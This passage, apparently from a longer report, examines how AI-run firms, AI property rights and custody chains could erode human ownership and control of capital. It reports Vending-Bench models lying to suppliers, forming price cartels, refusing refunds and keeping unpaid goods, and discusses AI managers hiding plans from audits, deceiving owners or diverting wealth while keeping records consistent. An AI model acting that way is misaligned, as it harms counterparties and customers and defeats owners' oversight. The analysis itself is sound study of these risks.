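A nominee who holds money for an AI system could keep it, but a foundation has no owner who could do so. The Danish foundation that controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk has no shareholders. The Cayman Islands allow a "foundation company" to continue without members as long as it has a supervisor. If a foundation's charter told its directors to follow an AI system's decisions, the foundation could use its money for the system's goals indefinitely. A law against AI ownership would not prevent this, because the foundation would own the money.

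### The A-corp proposal

Arbel and colleagues propose the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, as a more visible way for AI systems to use property. AI systems would run the company, but identifiable humans would own it. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. A public registry would record its owners, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was recorded.

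The owner first gives an AI manager a secret digital key that lets it spend the company's money and sign contracts. The manager can issue more limited credentials to other AI systems, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. Suppliers and banks check these credentials against the registry. Anything an AI system does with a valid credential counts as the company's act, so the company can't avoid a debt by blaming the AI system that incurred it. The owners usually can't lose more than they invested.

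A-corps would give victims a company to sue when a swarm of short-lived AI agents causes harm. They would also give the AI systems something to lose, since almost any goal requires money and computing power, and an AI manager whose company has to pay damages has less of both to pursue its goals. Arbel and colleagues expect this to deter harmful behavior whether or not AI systems feel anything. They doubt that enough people would adopt A-corps voluntarily and think the law should eventually require them for AI agents that deal with the public.

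A-corps would formally keep the human share of capital at 100 percent. The owners could take the profits as dividends, or close the company and keep its assets. But a manager with goals of its own has less reason to protect money that the owners can take away. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might therefore pay AI systems "salaries" by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. The AI systems would then effectively own assets that still formally belonged to humans.

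### How an AI-owned share would grow

The saving-gap formula applies to humans and AI systems just as it does to two groups of people. Suppose that AI systems own 1 percent of all capital, formally or effectively, and that humans own the other 99 percent. Both earn the same return, but AI systems spend a smaller fraction of their wealth each year. If the difference is d, the number of years until they own as much as humans is

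ln(99) / d

where ln is the natural logarithm. The gap would be 4 percentage points if humans spent 4 percent of their wealth a year and AI systems reinvested everything. It would be 15 points if capital returned 20 percent and humans spent three quarters of that.

| AI share of all capital | Years at a gap of 4 points | Years at a gap of 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 16 |
| 50% | 115 | 31 |
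| 90% | 170 | 45 |
| 99% | 230 | 61 |

In the 15-point case, human wealth would still grow by 5 percent a year. By the time AI systems' wealth matched human wealth, after 31 years, humans would have about 4.6 times their original wealth.

The size of the spending gap matters more than the starting share. If AI systems began with 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, they would take 58 years longer to match humans' holdings at a gap of 4 percentage points, but only 15 years longer at 15 points. Higher returns have the same effect as lower spending. If AI systems also earned 2 percentage points more than humans, the time to catch up from 1 percent at a 4-point spending gap would fall from 115 years to 77.

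The least certain assumption is that AI systems would save so much for so long. A system that spent heavily on its own projects would accumulate capital slowly or not at all. The formula also leaves out what AI systems earn by working. If human owners paid them 0.5 percent of human wealth each year and they saved it all, their wealth would match that of humans after about 49 years at a gap of 4 points.

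Taxes would slow the process. A yearly tax of 4 percent on AI-owned capital would cancel a 4-point gap and keep the AI share at 1 percent, even if people spent all the proceeds. A 15-point gap would require a 15 percent tax. Either tax would have to apply to capital that AI systems held through nominees.

### The case for barring AI ownership

If AI systems own no property, either legally or in effect, their share of capital cannot grow. All returns then go to humans, as Trammell and Patel assume, though perhaps to very few people.

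AI Frontiers argues against broad bans but acknowledges that a powerful AI system could use property and contracts to accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense. Copying increases this danger because one company could create a very large number of digital persons.

Chesterman mainly worries that companies could use AI personhood to escape responsibility. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for an accident, even though the car owned nothing. A related California rule, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

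A ban on formal ownership would not stop AI systems from accumulating wealth through nominees and foundations. To prevent that, governments would need to know who really controls each company, and other countries would need similar rules. AI Frontiers adds that a sufficiently powerful AI system might accumulate wealth even without legal status. It prefers narrower restrictions, such as barring AI systems from bank accounts or the stock market. These might protect the human share better than a ban on legal personhood, because an AI system that controls a company's bank account has little need for legal personhood.

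Some critics of the state laws would keep the bans but make them temporary. The Regulatory Review suggests letting the bans expire after ten years unless legislators renew them.

### The case for allowing it

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three scholars behind the A-corp proposal, go further in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*. They would give human-level AI systems the right to own property, make binding contracts and be free from coercion. They expect such systems to have goals that differ somewhat from their owners' goals, so a system would have little reason to work hard or invent anything if its owners kept everything it earned. They compare this to serfdom and cite research which found that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's GDP by nearly 18 percent.

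They also expect AI systems with rights to move to the work where they are most valuable. If the systems had no rights, their owners might prevent this. For example, OpenAI would be unlikely to let its best model work for Anthropic. Courts could also hold AI systems with rights to their promises and make them pay for harm they cause.

The comparison with serfs may not hold, because serfs had families and fields of their own to attend to, whereas developers might be able to train AI systems to work hard without pay. The case for paying AI systems is strongest if this training fails, but that is also when letting them accumulate wealth would be most dangerous.

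Salib and Goldstein accept that humans would own a smaller share. In one example, AI systems end up consuming half of all resources, but the economy grows faster because they have rights. Once the economy is more than twice as large as it would have been without those rights, the human half is worth more than the whole economy would have been. This would take about 35 years if growth were 2 percentage points a year faster.

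The AI share might rise above half, but people could still be better off if faster growth raised the return on their own capital and the prices of land and energy did not rise too far.

### Would AI systems end up owning everything?

An online commenter put this question to Salib and Goldstein about an earlier paper on AI rights. They replied that there were no guarantees, but that humans and AI systems could gain from trade for longer than most people assume. They imagined an AI system whose only goal is to find prime numbers and which is short of computer chips. Using a chip to control a robot that maintains its servers would leave one fewer for finding primes, so the system pays people to do the maintenance, perhaps with a vaccine that it can make cheaply. This is an example of what economists call comparative advantage, in which even a system that is better at every job can gain by leaving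 some of them to others.

One commenter objected that comparative advantage could not provide a living wage under full automation, because the economy could manufacture new workers whenever it needed them. If a person needs $5 an hour to live on and an extra robot with its own chip costs $2 an hour, the AI system would buy the robot instead of hiring the person. People would therefore still depend on what they owned.

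Another part of the reply applies better to people without wages. Salib and Goldstein compared humans to South Korea, which became rich while trading with the much richer United States. AI systems might come to own almost all property, but a small share of a vast total could still make humans immensely wealthy by today's standards. On this account, people would keep their purchasing power but lose most of their influence over production.

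Salib and Goldstein would also tax large fortunes, whether humans or AI systems owned them. Arbel and colleagues add that such taxes might do less economic harm when AI systems pay them, since AI systems may not respond by working less. They also point out that voters could limit the size of each A-corp based on how trustworthy it had proved.

As a compromise, the commenter proposed giving property rights to the first human-level AI systems but not to later ones, perhaps with a cap on how much they could own. If the cap were 10 percent of all capital, AI systems that began with 1 percent would reach it after 16 years at a saving gap of 15 points, or 60 years at a gap of 4. After that, they would have to spend more, give some of their wealth away or hide it behind nominees.

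## Firms that people own and AI systems run

A cap that limited AI systems to 10 percent of capital would leave humans owning 90 percent, but it would not give them any say in how firms used that capital. Ownership normally combines the rights to receive a firm's profits, direct the firm and sell it. A barber who owns her shop has all three rights, while someone with 100 shares in a listed company has a weaker version of each. The shareholder receives a dividend only when the directors declare one. She helps choose the directors and votes on a few large matters such as mergers. She can sell her shares without anyone's permission, but she needs a buyer.

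Owners can remain customers with only the first or third of these rights, but they need the second to steer production as investors.

### Owners who don't run their firms

Shareholders gave up daily control of large companies long before AI. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest US corporations outside banking. They judged that managers controlled 44 percent of these companies, because no shareholder owned enough stock to overrule them. At the telephone company AT&T, the largest shareholder owned less than 1 percent.

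Small owners have little reason to monitor the firms they own. If a $50,000 investigation into bad management would raise a firm's value by $10 million, the owners as a group should pay for it. But an owner with 0.1 percent would gain only $10,000, so she would lose money by paying for it alone. A country that gave every citizen an equal stake in every firm would have very inattentive owners, though a public fund could do the monitoring for them.

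Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when an owner (the principal) relies on a manager (the agent) who wants different things and whose work she can't fully observe. Michael Jensen and William Meckling analyzed the costs of this problem in a 1976 paper. Suppose a manager who owns 1 percent of a firm wants a company jet that costs $10 million and would bring in $2 million of business. The firm would lose $8 million, but the manager's share of the loss would be only $80,000, so he buys the jet if it is worth more than that to him.

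An AI manager might pursue something other than what its owners want, even though it would have no use for perks such as a company jet. This could happen because the owners described their wishes badly or because training gave the AI different goals. The AI could also make far more decisions than the owners could check.

### AI systems as shopkeepers

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, tests how AI models behave when they run a business. Each model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine and has one simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Under its instructions, only its final bank balance counts.

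The table lists each model's average balance over six runs alongside the conduct described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Some of this conduct occurred in separate games where models competed at the same location.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods without paying |
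| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure available or its reasoning shows that it made the figure up. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts.

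Astra earned the most and did not lie, so high profits did not require cheating. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier model that behaved better than its predecessors but earned less, so the relationship between honesty and profit is unclear.

The models have become much more reliable. In one run from the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Andon Labs founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock its machine, announced that the business had closed, and then sent an email complaining about "unauthorized fees". Current models can keep trading for the whole year but are still far from expert. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance. *AutoVend* (2026) tested AI agents on a network of vending machines where every restocking visit costs money.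 Four of the five agents did worse than a program that followed fixed inventory rules.

AI systems have had more trouble with real customers. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claude lost money, partly by selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded after the first phase that "we would not hire" it. The Decoder reports that newer models and tools later made the shop profitable, although people could still manipulate the AI.

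Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded a similar machine to give away its entire stock. They forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended its AI supervisor's authority, and the AI systems accepted them. Owners get little benefit from an AI manager's obedience, even if it is perfect, when the manager can't tell who they are.

Andon Labs also opened a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna chose the stock and hired two people. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. By September, Luna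 had $60,000 left, and the shop's sales were well below the cost of running the AI system, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

It is unclear how much Luna decides. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the AI manager's voice, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and takes hard questions to "the Board". The SFGate reporter wrote that humans still had to rubber-stamp its decisions, and a clerk told another reporter that it was almost as if he ran the store himself. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) notes that the founders also helped with permits. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

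In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a whole business over to AI agents with access to email, phones and banking. It is a research preview with a waiting list. These trials are weak evidence about large companies because the businesses are tiny and their owners watch them unusually closely to study them.

### Would today's controls work on an AI manager?

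Owners now rely on boards, takeovers, pay, audits, legal liability and reputation to keep managers in line. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but finding a successor may take months. Replacing an AI manager could be much quicker. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Petersson says Andon Labs will switch to better models as developers release them.

Directors would find it harder to know when to replace an AI manager. If it made 1,000 decisions a day and the board met every two months, it would make about 60,000 decisions between meetings. Directors already get much of their information from the managers they supervise. An independent AI system could also report to them. Even if they replaced the manager, a new one from the same developer might have the same faults.

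Takeovers put pressure on managers who waste money. If bad management has reduced a firm's value from $100 million to $70 million, an outsider can buy it for $85 million, replace the managers and gain $15 million. Cheap AI managers should make such takeovers more profitable, but only if a better manager is available, which might not be the case if most firms used the same few AI models. Takeovers also do little for owners who care about more than money, because buyers have no financial reason to take over a profitable firm whose owners detest what it makes.

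Firms pay executives partly in shares so that the executives lose money when the owners do. An AI system that can't own anything can't be paid in shares, and letting it keep some of its earnings would help it build its own wealth. But owners can write an AI manager's goal directly into its instructions, which they can't do with a human.

A goal that is too narrow can produce behavior the owners would not want. In the competitive version of Vending-Bench, where the task was to make more money than the other models, Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty. Explicit rules can help; in a separate test cited by TechRepublic, telling AI managers not to coerce other AI systems reduced the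 worst behavior in every model.

Audits might work better on AI managers than on people, because Andon Labs was able to compare the models' emails with their written reasoning, whereas no auditor can read a human executive's thoughts. But one simulated year of running a vending machine typically produces at least 60 million tokens of output, or about 45 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 3,000 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work, to audit a business that earns perhaps $15,000. Owners would need AI auditors, which might miss the same things as the manager if both came from one developer. Models could also learn to leave incriminating plans out of their written reasoning.

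Legal penalties deter human managers, who can lose their money or freedom. The US Sherman Act allows up to ten years in prison for price-fixing. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognized at one point that price-fixing might violate this law but later moved toward similar arrangements. The test had no working supervision, since every complaint to management received the same automated reply. Real courts could fine the firm, which would give its owners a reason to restrain the AI manager. But if the owners had already lost control, they would pay the fines without being able to stop the conduct.

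A human manager who cheats one employer may struggle to find another. The developer of an AI model could lose customers everywhere after one scandal, so it has a strong reason to prevent misconduct that buyers would discover and dislike. That reason is weaker when the misconduct benefits the buyer, since some firms might quietly prefer a model that lies to their suppliers.

### Losing control before title

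Millidge thinks owners will lose control well before they lose their shares. Managers know a firm from the inside and care about it far more than an investor with small stakes in hundreds of firms. He argues that in practice investors can do little more than prevent the worst abuses. AI managers would also think faster than the firms' owners, coordinate better with one another and work in new industries that investors did not understand. Humans might still own most firms on paper years after they had stopped making the important decisions, so ownership statistics would not show the loss of control.

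In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one commenter argued that owners would stay aware of what their AI systems were doing and could replace them if they disliked the results. The commenter noted that shareholders today know little about their companies, yet the companies still largely serve shareholders' interests, and people are happy to buy shares. The commenter also thought AI-run firms would probably let shareholders spend their profits on art if they wanted to, and could not see how shareholders would lose their purchasing power unless something else went badly wrong.

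This reply assumes that AI systems will not deceive their owners on a large scale or tamper with the measurements that owners rely on. The commenter guessed perhaps a 20 percent chance that AI systems would secretly scheme, and perhaps a 10 percent chance of serious deception if they did not. Together, these guesses give a 28 percent chance that the assumption fails. Vending-Bench provides little evidence about this risk, because the AI systems lied to suppliers and rivals, as described above, and their lies tended to make money for the owner.

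One of the paper's authors answered that owners are poorly informed even now. The author had little idea what the companies in their own portfolio were doing and suspected that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in theirs. Even an owner who notices a problem may not be able to afford to fix it. A firm with $100 million in annual sales and $96 million in costs earns $4 million. If human review of important decisions raised its costs by 5 percent, it would lose $800,000 a year unless it could charge more, and rivals without such reviews could keep their prices low.

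This competitive pressure threatens people's ability to steer firms more than their purchasing power, because a firm that gives in to it still makes money for its owners. Diversified owners could resist it together by demanding human review at every firm, since someone who owns part of every firm in an industry loses little when one takes customers from another. They would have to coordinate, though, and fund managers cast many of their votes. A law could require the same reviews, but foreign competitors might not have to follow it.

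### A firm that pays but does not listen

An AI-run firm could pay out all its profits but ignore everything else its owners ask. If they voted to stop making weapons, it would keep making them. A woman with $200,000 of its shares, earning 20 percent, would still receive $40,000 a year to spend as she likes, even though she has no say in what the firm does.

Many investors already accept having no vote in the firms they own. When Snap, the company behind Snapchat, went public in 2017, it sold investors $3.4 billion of non-voting shares. An owner can sell these shares, but the buyer won't have a vote either.

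Owners do have some influence over a firm's growth if it pays out all its profits as dividends. The firm then has to borrow or sell new shares to expand, and its owners can invest their dividends in other firms instead. This can make it harder for the firm to build new factories, though the owners still can't change what it does with its existing ones. A firm that kept some of its profits would depend less on its owners to fund expansion.

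### A firm that never pays

A firm that always reinvests its profits gives its owners nothing to spend. US courts usually let directors decide whether to pay dividends, but there are exceptions. In 1916 Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends so that Ford Motor Company could expand and cut the price of its cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10 percent of the company, sued. In 1919 Michigan's supreme court ordered the company to pay about $19 million in dividends but allowed the expansion.

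Shareholders can still become rich without dividends if they can sell their shares. Berkshire Hathaway, the company Warren Buffett built, last paid a dividend in 1967, and owners who needed cash have sold shares at a large profit. Buyers could expect the company to eventually pay dividends, buy back shares or sell its businesses. If an AI manager could prevent all of these forever, the only financial reason to buy a share would be the hope of reselling it for more.

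Selling shares also works better for one owner than for all owners together. If every firm reinvested all its profits, human shareholders would have no income from capital to spend on one another's shares. They would need buyers with money from elsewhere, perhaps AI systems that own wealth. Selling to those systems would let people buy food if firms still produced it, but it would reduce the human share of capital.

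Waiting for profits is also riskier when owners might lose control. Suppose a firm has $100 of capital that returns 20 percent a year, and its owners discount future income at the same rate. Each year there is a 5 percent chance that they permanently lose the power to collect anything. If the firm pays out $20 a year, its shares are worth about $76. If it reinvests everything for 20 years and then pays out the resulting $3,800 or so, its shares are worth about $36.

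If owners faced no risk of losing control, both firms would be worth $100. An owner who wants growth can still insist on dividends and invest them in other firms, which protects her as long as owners don't lose control of all firms at once.

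## Claims held through custodians and funds

A dividend usually passes through several institutions before it reaches a saver. A worker with a pension in an index fund does not appear in the records of the companies she partly owns. If one of these institutions failed her, she could lose her capital even if every company stayed profitable and kept acting in its owners' interests.

### From the company to the saver

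The table follows one share of a large US company that an index fund holds for a worker's pension plan.

| Institution | What it records | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Cede & Co. as owner of most of its shares | Dividends and votes to registered owners |
| Depository | How many shares each bank or broker has | Payments and voting rights to those banks and brokers |
| Custodian bank | How many shares each fund has | Enough shares to cover what its records show, and the dividends on them |
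| Index fund | How many fund units the plan has | A proportional part of the fund's value |
| Pension plan | The worker's balance | Benefits under the plan's rules |

The depository is the Depository Trust Company (DTC), and Cede & Co. is the nominee whose name appears on company registers. DTC holds securities worth over $114 trillion, including about 90 percent of all US securities, according to its parent company, DTCC. A custodian holds securities on behalf of others and records who is entitled to them. State Street, one of the largest custodians, had $53.8 trillion under custody or administration in 2025, according to the company's *Investment Services*. The two totals overlap because the same share can appear in the records of both DTC and a custodian.

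Wall Street adopted this system around 1970, when brokers could no longer keep up with the paper certificates they had to deliver after each trade. DTC stored the certificates and began recording sales as changes in its ledger. A saver can now sell her shares through a broker in seconds, but she depends on several sets of records she can't see.

### What a security entitlement is

Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted, governs most of these records. Someone who holds shares through a bank or broker has a "security entitlement", which CALI's *Article 8 Sections* defines as a set of rights and a property interest in a financial asset. The official comment on the law, published by the D.C. Council (1997), contrasts this with owning a paper certificate. The owner of a stolen certificate can demand it back from whoever has it, unless that person bought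 it without knowing of the theft. The holder of an entitlement has rights against her own broker and a proportional interest in the shares the broker holds, but no particular share to trace.

If her broker wrongly sells those shares, she usually can't recover them from the buyer. The New York version, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 8-503*, protects a buyer who paid for the shares and obtained control of them, unless he colluded with the broker. According to the comment, the buyer might be a pension fund, so taking the shares back would often move the loss to other savers.

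Entitlements give customers strong protection against a broker's ordinary creditors. These creditors cannot claim the shares needed to cover customers' claims because those shares are not the broker's property, according to Massachusetts General Court's *Section 8-503*. But a bank that lent the broker money and took customers' shares as security ranks ahead of the customers if it has "control", roughly the power to sell the shares without the broker's help. If a clearing corporation such as DTC ran short of shares, its secured lenders would rank ahead of customers even without control, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 8-511*.

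Suppose a broker holds 1,000 shares for customers, illegally pledges 300 of them to a bank for its own loan, and then fails. The bank has control of those 300 shares and takes them. The customers divide the remaining 700 in proportion to what each should have had, regardless of who bought first, so each recovers 70 percent.

Insurance from the broker-funded Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers much of the rest, up to $500,000 per customer, as a second comment published by the D.C. Council explains. A customer who should have had $900,000 receives $630,000 from the pool and the missing $270,000 from SIPC. A customer who should have had $5 million receives $3.5 million from the pool and $500,000 from SIPC, and loses the remaining $1 million.

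### Direct holding in Finland

Finland requires its own residents to hold shares in Finnish companies directly. Each investor has an account in her own name at the national depository, although a bank usually operates it for her. If the bank failed, the depository would still have a record of her shares, and she could ask another bank to take over the account. Foreign investors can use nominees, and Finns who buy foreign shares generally hold them through a chain of intermediaries like the American one.

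Direct holding protects owners from a broker that doesn't hold all the assets it owes its clients, but it makes them depend more on a single register. In 1994 a Russian aluminum smelter in Krasnoyarsk, which kept its own shareholder register, fell out with a British metals trader and deleted the trader's stake of roughly a fifth of the company. Russia later required companies with many shareholders to use an independent registrar.

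### More claims than shares

The American system for holding shares can lose track of who owns what even when no one steals anything. In 2013 Dole Food's controlling shareholder bought out the other shareholders for $13.50 a share. They sued and settled for another $2.74 a share. Only 36,793,758 shares were eligible, but people submitted apparently valid claims for 49,164,415.

Laster (2017), the Delaware judge in *In re Dole Food Company, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, identified two likely causes of the duplicate claims. More than 32 million shares had changed hands in the last three days before the buyout, and DTC had not yet recorded all of those trades. Short sellers had also borrowed about 2.9 million shares and sold them. A shareholder may not know that her broker has lent out her shares, so she and the person who bought them from the short seller can both submit what looks like a valid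 claim for the same share.

The claims administrator matched the largest claims against DTC's ledger, which reduced the excess by only 48,758 shares. It then wrote to 127 banks and brokers, and 18 replied. Tracing every trade could have required records from more than 800 firms. If the court had divided the money among all the claims, the true owners would have received only 75 percent of what they were owed. Laster instead sent the settlement through DTC to the banks and brokers on its ledger and left them to determine who should get it.

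US trades now settle in one day instead of three, so fewer are unrecorded at any moment. Share lending can still produce two claimants for one share.

### When the intermediary fails

MF Global, a US broker that had bet heavily on European government bonds, went bankrupt in October 2011. In its last days it had used customers' money to meet its own obligations, and about $1.6 billion was missing. Most of the customers traded futures, which the Securities Investor Protection Corporation does not insure. A court-appointed trustee recovered money from banks and from other parts of the company, and by 2014 customers were getting back everything they had lost. The recovery depended on the trustee, regulators and the bankruptcy court, and some customers had waited more than two years.

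Customers of Lehman Brothers' London arm waited longer after it failed in September 2008. By one estimate, it held about $40 billion for hedge funds and other clients but had reused some $22 billion of that for itself. Many clients had agreed to this reuse in exchange for cheaper loans, which made them ordinary creditors for those assets. Lehman had also deposited about $1 billion of clients' cash with a German sister bank that failed too. English courts spent years deciding who was entitled to what. Ordinary creditors had received their full claims by 2014 and later received interest, but some hedge funds had closed long before then because they could not reach their assets.

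In both cases, customers eventually recovered the full amount they were owed through the courts, but they weren't compensated for the delay. Because these failures are famous, they don't show how often custody chains fail. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) says that at least 99 percent of eligible customers of failed brokers have recovered their investments since Congress created SIPC in 1970.

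An owner can also lose the use of a claim for years while every intermediary stays solvent. Euroclear, a Belgian company with a role in Europe similar to DTC's, froze around €190 billion belonging to Russia's central bank after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Many private Russians also lost access to their foreign shares, which they held through Russia's national depository. The depository had an account at Euroclear, and the European Union sanctioned the depository in June 2022. A dentist in Moscow could therefore be unable to sell her Apple shares even though no sanctions named her. In 2024 a Russian scheme let small investors each offer up to 100,000 rubles' worth of frozen shares to foreigners with money stuck in Russia, but they sold only a fraction of what they offered.

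Russia retaliated by seizing about €3 billion in cash that Euroclear's clients held there. In 2025 Euroclear repaid its Western clients from frozen Russian money. Whether customers recovered their property therefore depended on which governments had power over the company holding it.

### A business that left its owners' company

The owners of the Chinese payment company Alipay held it through Alibaba, and they lost control of it when Alibaba did. The American company Yahoo owned about 43 percent of Alibaba, and the Japanese company SoftBank owned about 30 percent. In 2009 and 2010 Alibaba moved Alipay, which had begun as part of Alibaba, to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, for about $51 million. Alibaba still controlled Alipay through contracts until Ma ended them in early 2011. He said China's central bank would not otherwise give Alipay a license, because it restricted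 foreign ownership of payment companies.

Yahoo said it learned of the transfers only in March 2011, which Alibaba disputed. Yahoo's shareholders found out in May. Their shares were still valid and their brokers' records were accurate, but someone else now owned part of what the shares had represented.

Yahoo and SoftBank negotiated a settlement that July. It entitled Alibaba to 37.5 percent of Alipay's value if Alipay went public, with a minimum of $2 billion and a maximum of $6 billion. After further negotiations, Alibaba received a 33 percent stake in Alipay's parent company in 2019. Investors had valued the parent at about $150 billion a year earlier, which would have made the stake worth roughly $50 billion. Two very large shareholders had used their bargaining power to recover about a third of the business for the owners, without a court order.

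### Who votes for the savers

Voting rights pass down the same chain as dividends, but they usually stop at the fund manager. Cede & Co. passes its votes to banks and brokers, which take instructions from the fund. A worker in the pension plan therefore receives the financial benefit of the shares but usually has no vote on the company's directors.

A few fund managers cast a large fraction of the votes at large US companies. At the end of 2025, BlackRock managed about $14 trillion, Vanguard about $12 trillion and State Street's fund business more than $5 trillion. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst found that in 2018 these three held about a fifth of the shares of the average large US company but cast about a quarter of the votes, since many other shareholders don't vote. If all three oppose a proposal, it needs about two thirds of the remaining votes to reach a majority.

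Fund managers have begun to let savers choose how to vote, usually from a short list of policies, but few savers have done so. In Vanguard's 2025 trial, around 80,000 of nearly 4 million eligible investors made a choice. BlackRock's program began with pension funds and other institutions, and by 2025 clients with only about a quarter of the eligible money had joined. So even without AI, savers already leave most of their influence over companies to a few institutions.

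In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business said it would stop using outside voting advisers in the United States and analyze company proposals with its own AI platform. Software could help a small pension fund read thousands of proposals it now ignores. The software could even vote as each saver would want, if each had an AI system with a record of her views.

An AI manager seeking shareholders' approval could tailor its proposals to the AI models that advise funds on how to vote. Reporters once emptied a software-run vending machine using forged board minutes, and they had to fool only the software. If a few models advised most funds, one successful trick could sway most of the votes at once. An unintended error in one of those models would also push many votes in the same direction.

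### Shares as tokens

A tokenized share is a digital token that represents a share and is recorded on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, so no single firm can secretly change it. In the Dole case, Laster suggested that such a ledger could solve the problem by keeping one current and complete list of owners.

DTC launched its own token service on October 28, 2026. A bank moves shares into a special account at DTC, which creates the same number of tokens and locks the shares until someone destroys the tokens. This prevents the bank from transferring the same holding twice. The bank can let customers use them, but DTC recognizes only the bank as the tokens' holder, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Launch Of DTCC’s Tokenization Service* (2026). The customer still depends on the bank's records to show what she owns.

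The service started with 34 eligible securities and 20 banks and brokers signed up. Customers may also soon be able to trade tokens on ordinary exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved tokenized trading on Nasdaq in March (*Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change*, 2026). Under Nasdaq's plan, buyers could choose to receive tokens, which would trade alongside ordinary shares and carry the same rights.

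A company can shorten the chain of intermediaries by issuing tokens itself. JD Supra's *Statement on Tokenized Securities* describes a model in which the blockchain is part of the company's official register, so transferring a token changes the registered owner. Finland does something similar with an ordinary database.

SEC (2026) staff warned in January that a token created by a firm other than the company that issued the shares may carry none of a shareholder's rights and may expose its holder to that firm's bankruptcy. In Investing News Network's *67 Companies Shun Blockchain Stocks* (2026), Thomas Eichenberger of the Swiss bank Sygnum says that a token that only tracks a share's price can look identical on a screen to one that is the share.

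In September the SEC began allowing tokenized shares to trade on venues that are not registered exchanges. The tokens must carry dividends and votes, which many tokens sold outside the United States do not, according to The Paypers' *Wells Fargo, Intuit reportedly object to OKXICE share tokenisation*. A venue must also notify a company before offering tokens created by someone else, and the company has 30 days to object (The Block, *CoreWeave, Broadcom, Verizon among nine companies objecting to tokenized trading*, 2026).

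OKXICE, a joint venture between the crypto exchange OKX and the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, planned to offer 63 stocks under these rules. By November 5, 67 companies had objected, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and some whose stocks OKXICE had not planned to offer. Applied Optoelectronics, one of the first to object, said investors might wrongly think it had endorsed the tokens. The objections limit this route for now, though each applies to only one venue.

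### If AI systems run every link

Computers already keep nearly all ownership records, and no person could check them trade by trade. DTCC's subsidiaries processed $4.7 quadrillion in transactions in 2025. Human checking works mainly because separate firms keep separate records and employ people who gain nothing by hiding another firm's mistakes. If a custodian claims 1,000 shares and DTC's ledger shows 800, someone at one of the two firms is likely to question the difference.

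Comparing a custodian's records with outside records only helps if somebody does it. Bernard Madoff acted as his clients' broker, custodian and investment manager, so the only records they saw were his. When his fraud collapsed in 2008, their statements showed about $64.8 billion, nearly all of it fictitious. The SEC had investigated him more than once but had never checked his supposed holdings with the Depository Trust Company (DTC), a step that would have exposed him.

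AI systems from one developer could recreate this problem across firms that look independent. If the same model ran the custodian, the fund and the depository, a shared flaw could produce the same wrong number in all three sets of records. A model that diverted wealth could also keep the records consistent. Diverting even a thousandth of what DTC holds would take $114 billion.

Long chains also need to be extremely reliable when people depend on them for life. Suppose each of five institutions has a 0.1 percent chance per year of permanently losing a saver's claim, independently of the others. Her chance of still having the claim after 50 years is

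0.999^(5 × 50) ≈ 0.78

If the yearly risk at each institution is 0.01 percent, she has about a 98 percent chance of avoiding a loss. Today, a retiree can partly make up for such a loss with a state pension funded by workers, and a younger person can do so by earning more. Someone in a fully automated economy could do neither. She could reduce the risk by spreading her savings over several chains of institutions, provided they did not all use the same depository or software.

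Insurance would help less in a widespread failure. SIPC's fund holds around $5 billion, and SIPC also has a line of credit from the US Treasury. Its record suggests this is enough for most single failures, but the fund is less than 0.05% of what DTC holds. If AI systems corrupted records at many firms at once, savers would need governments to pay them or to decide whose records to believe.
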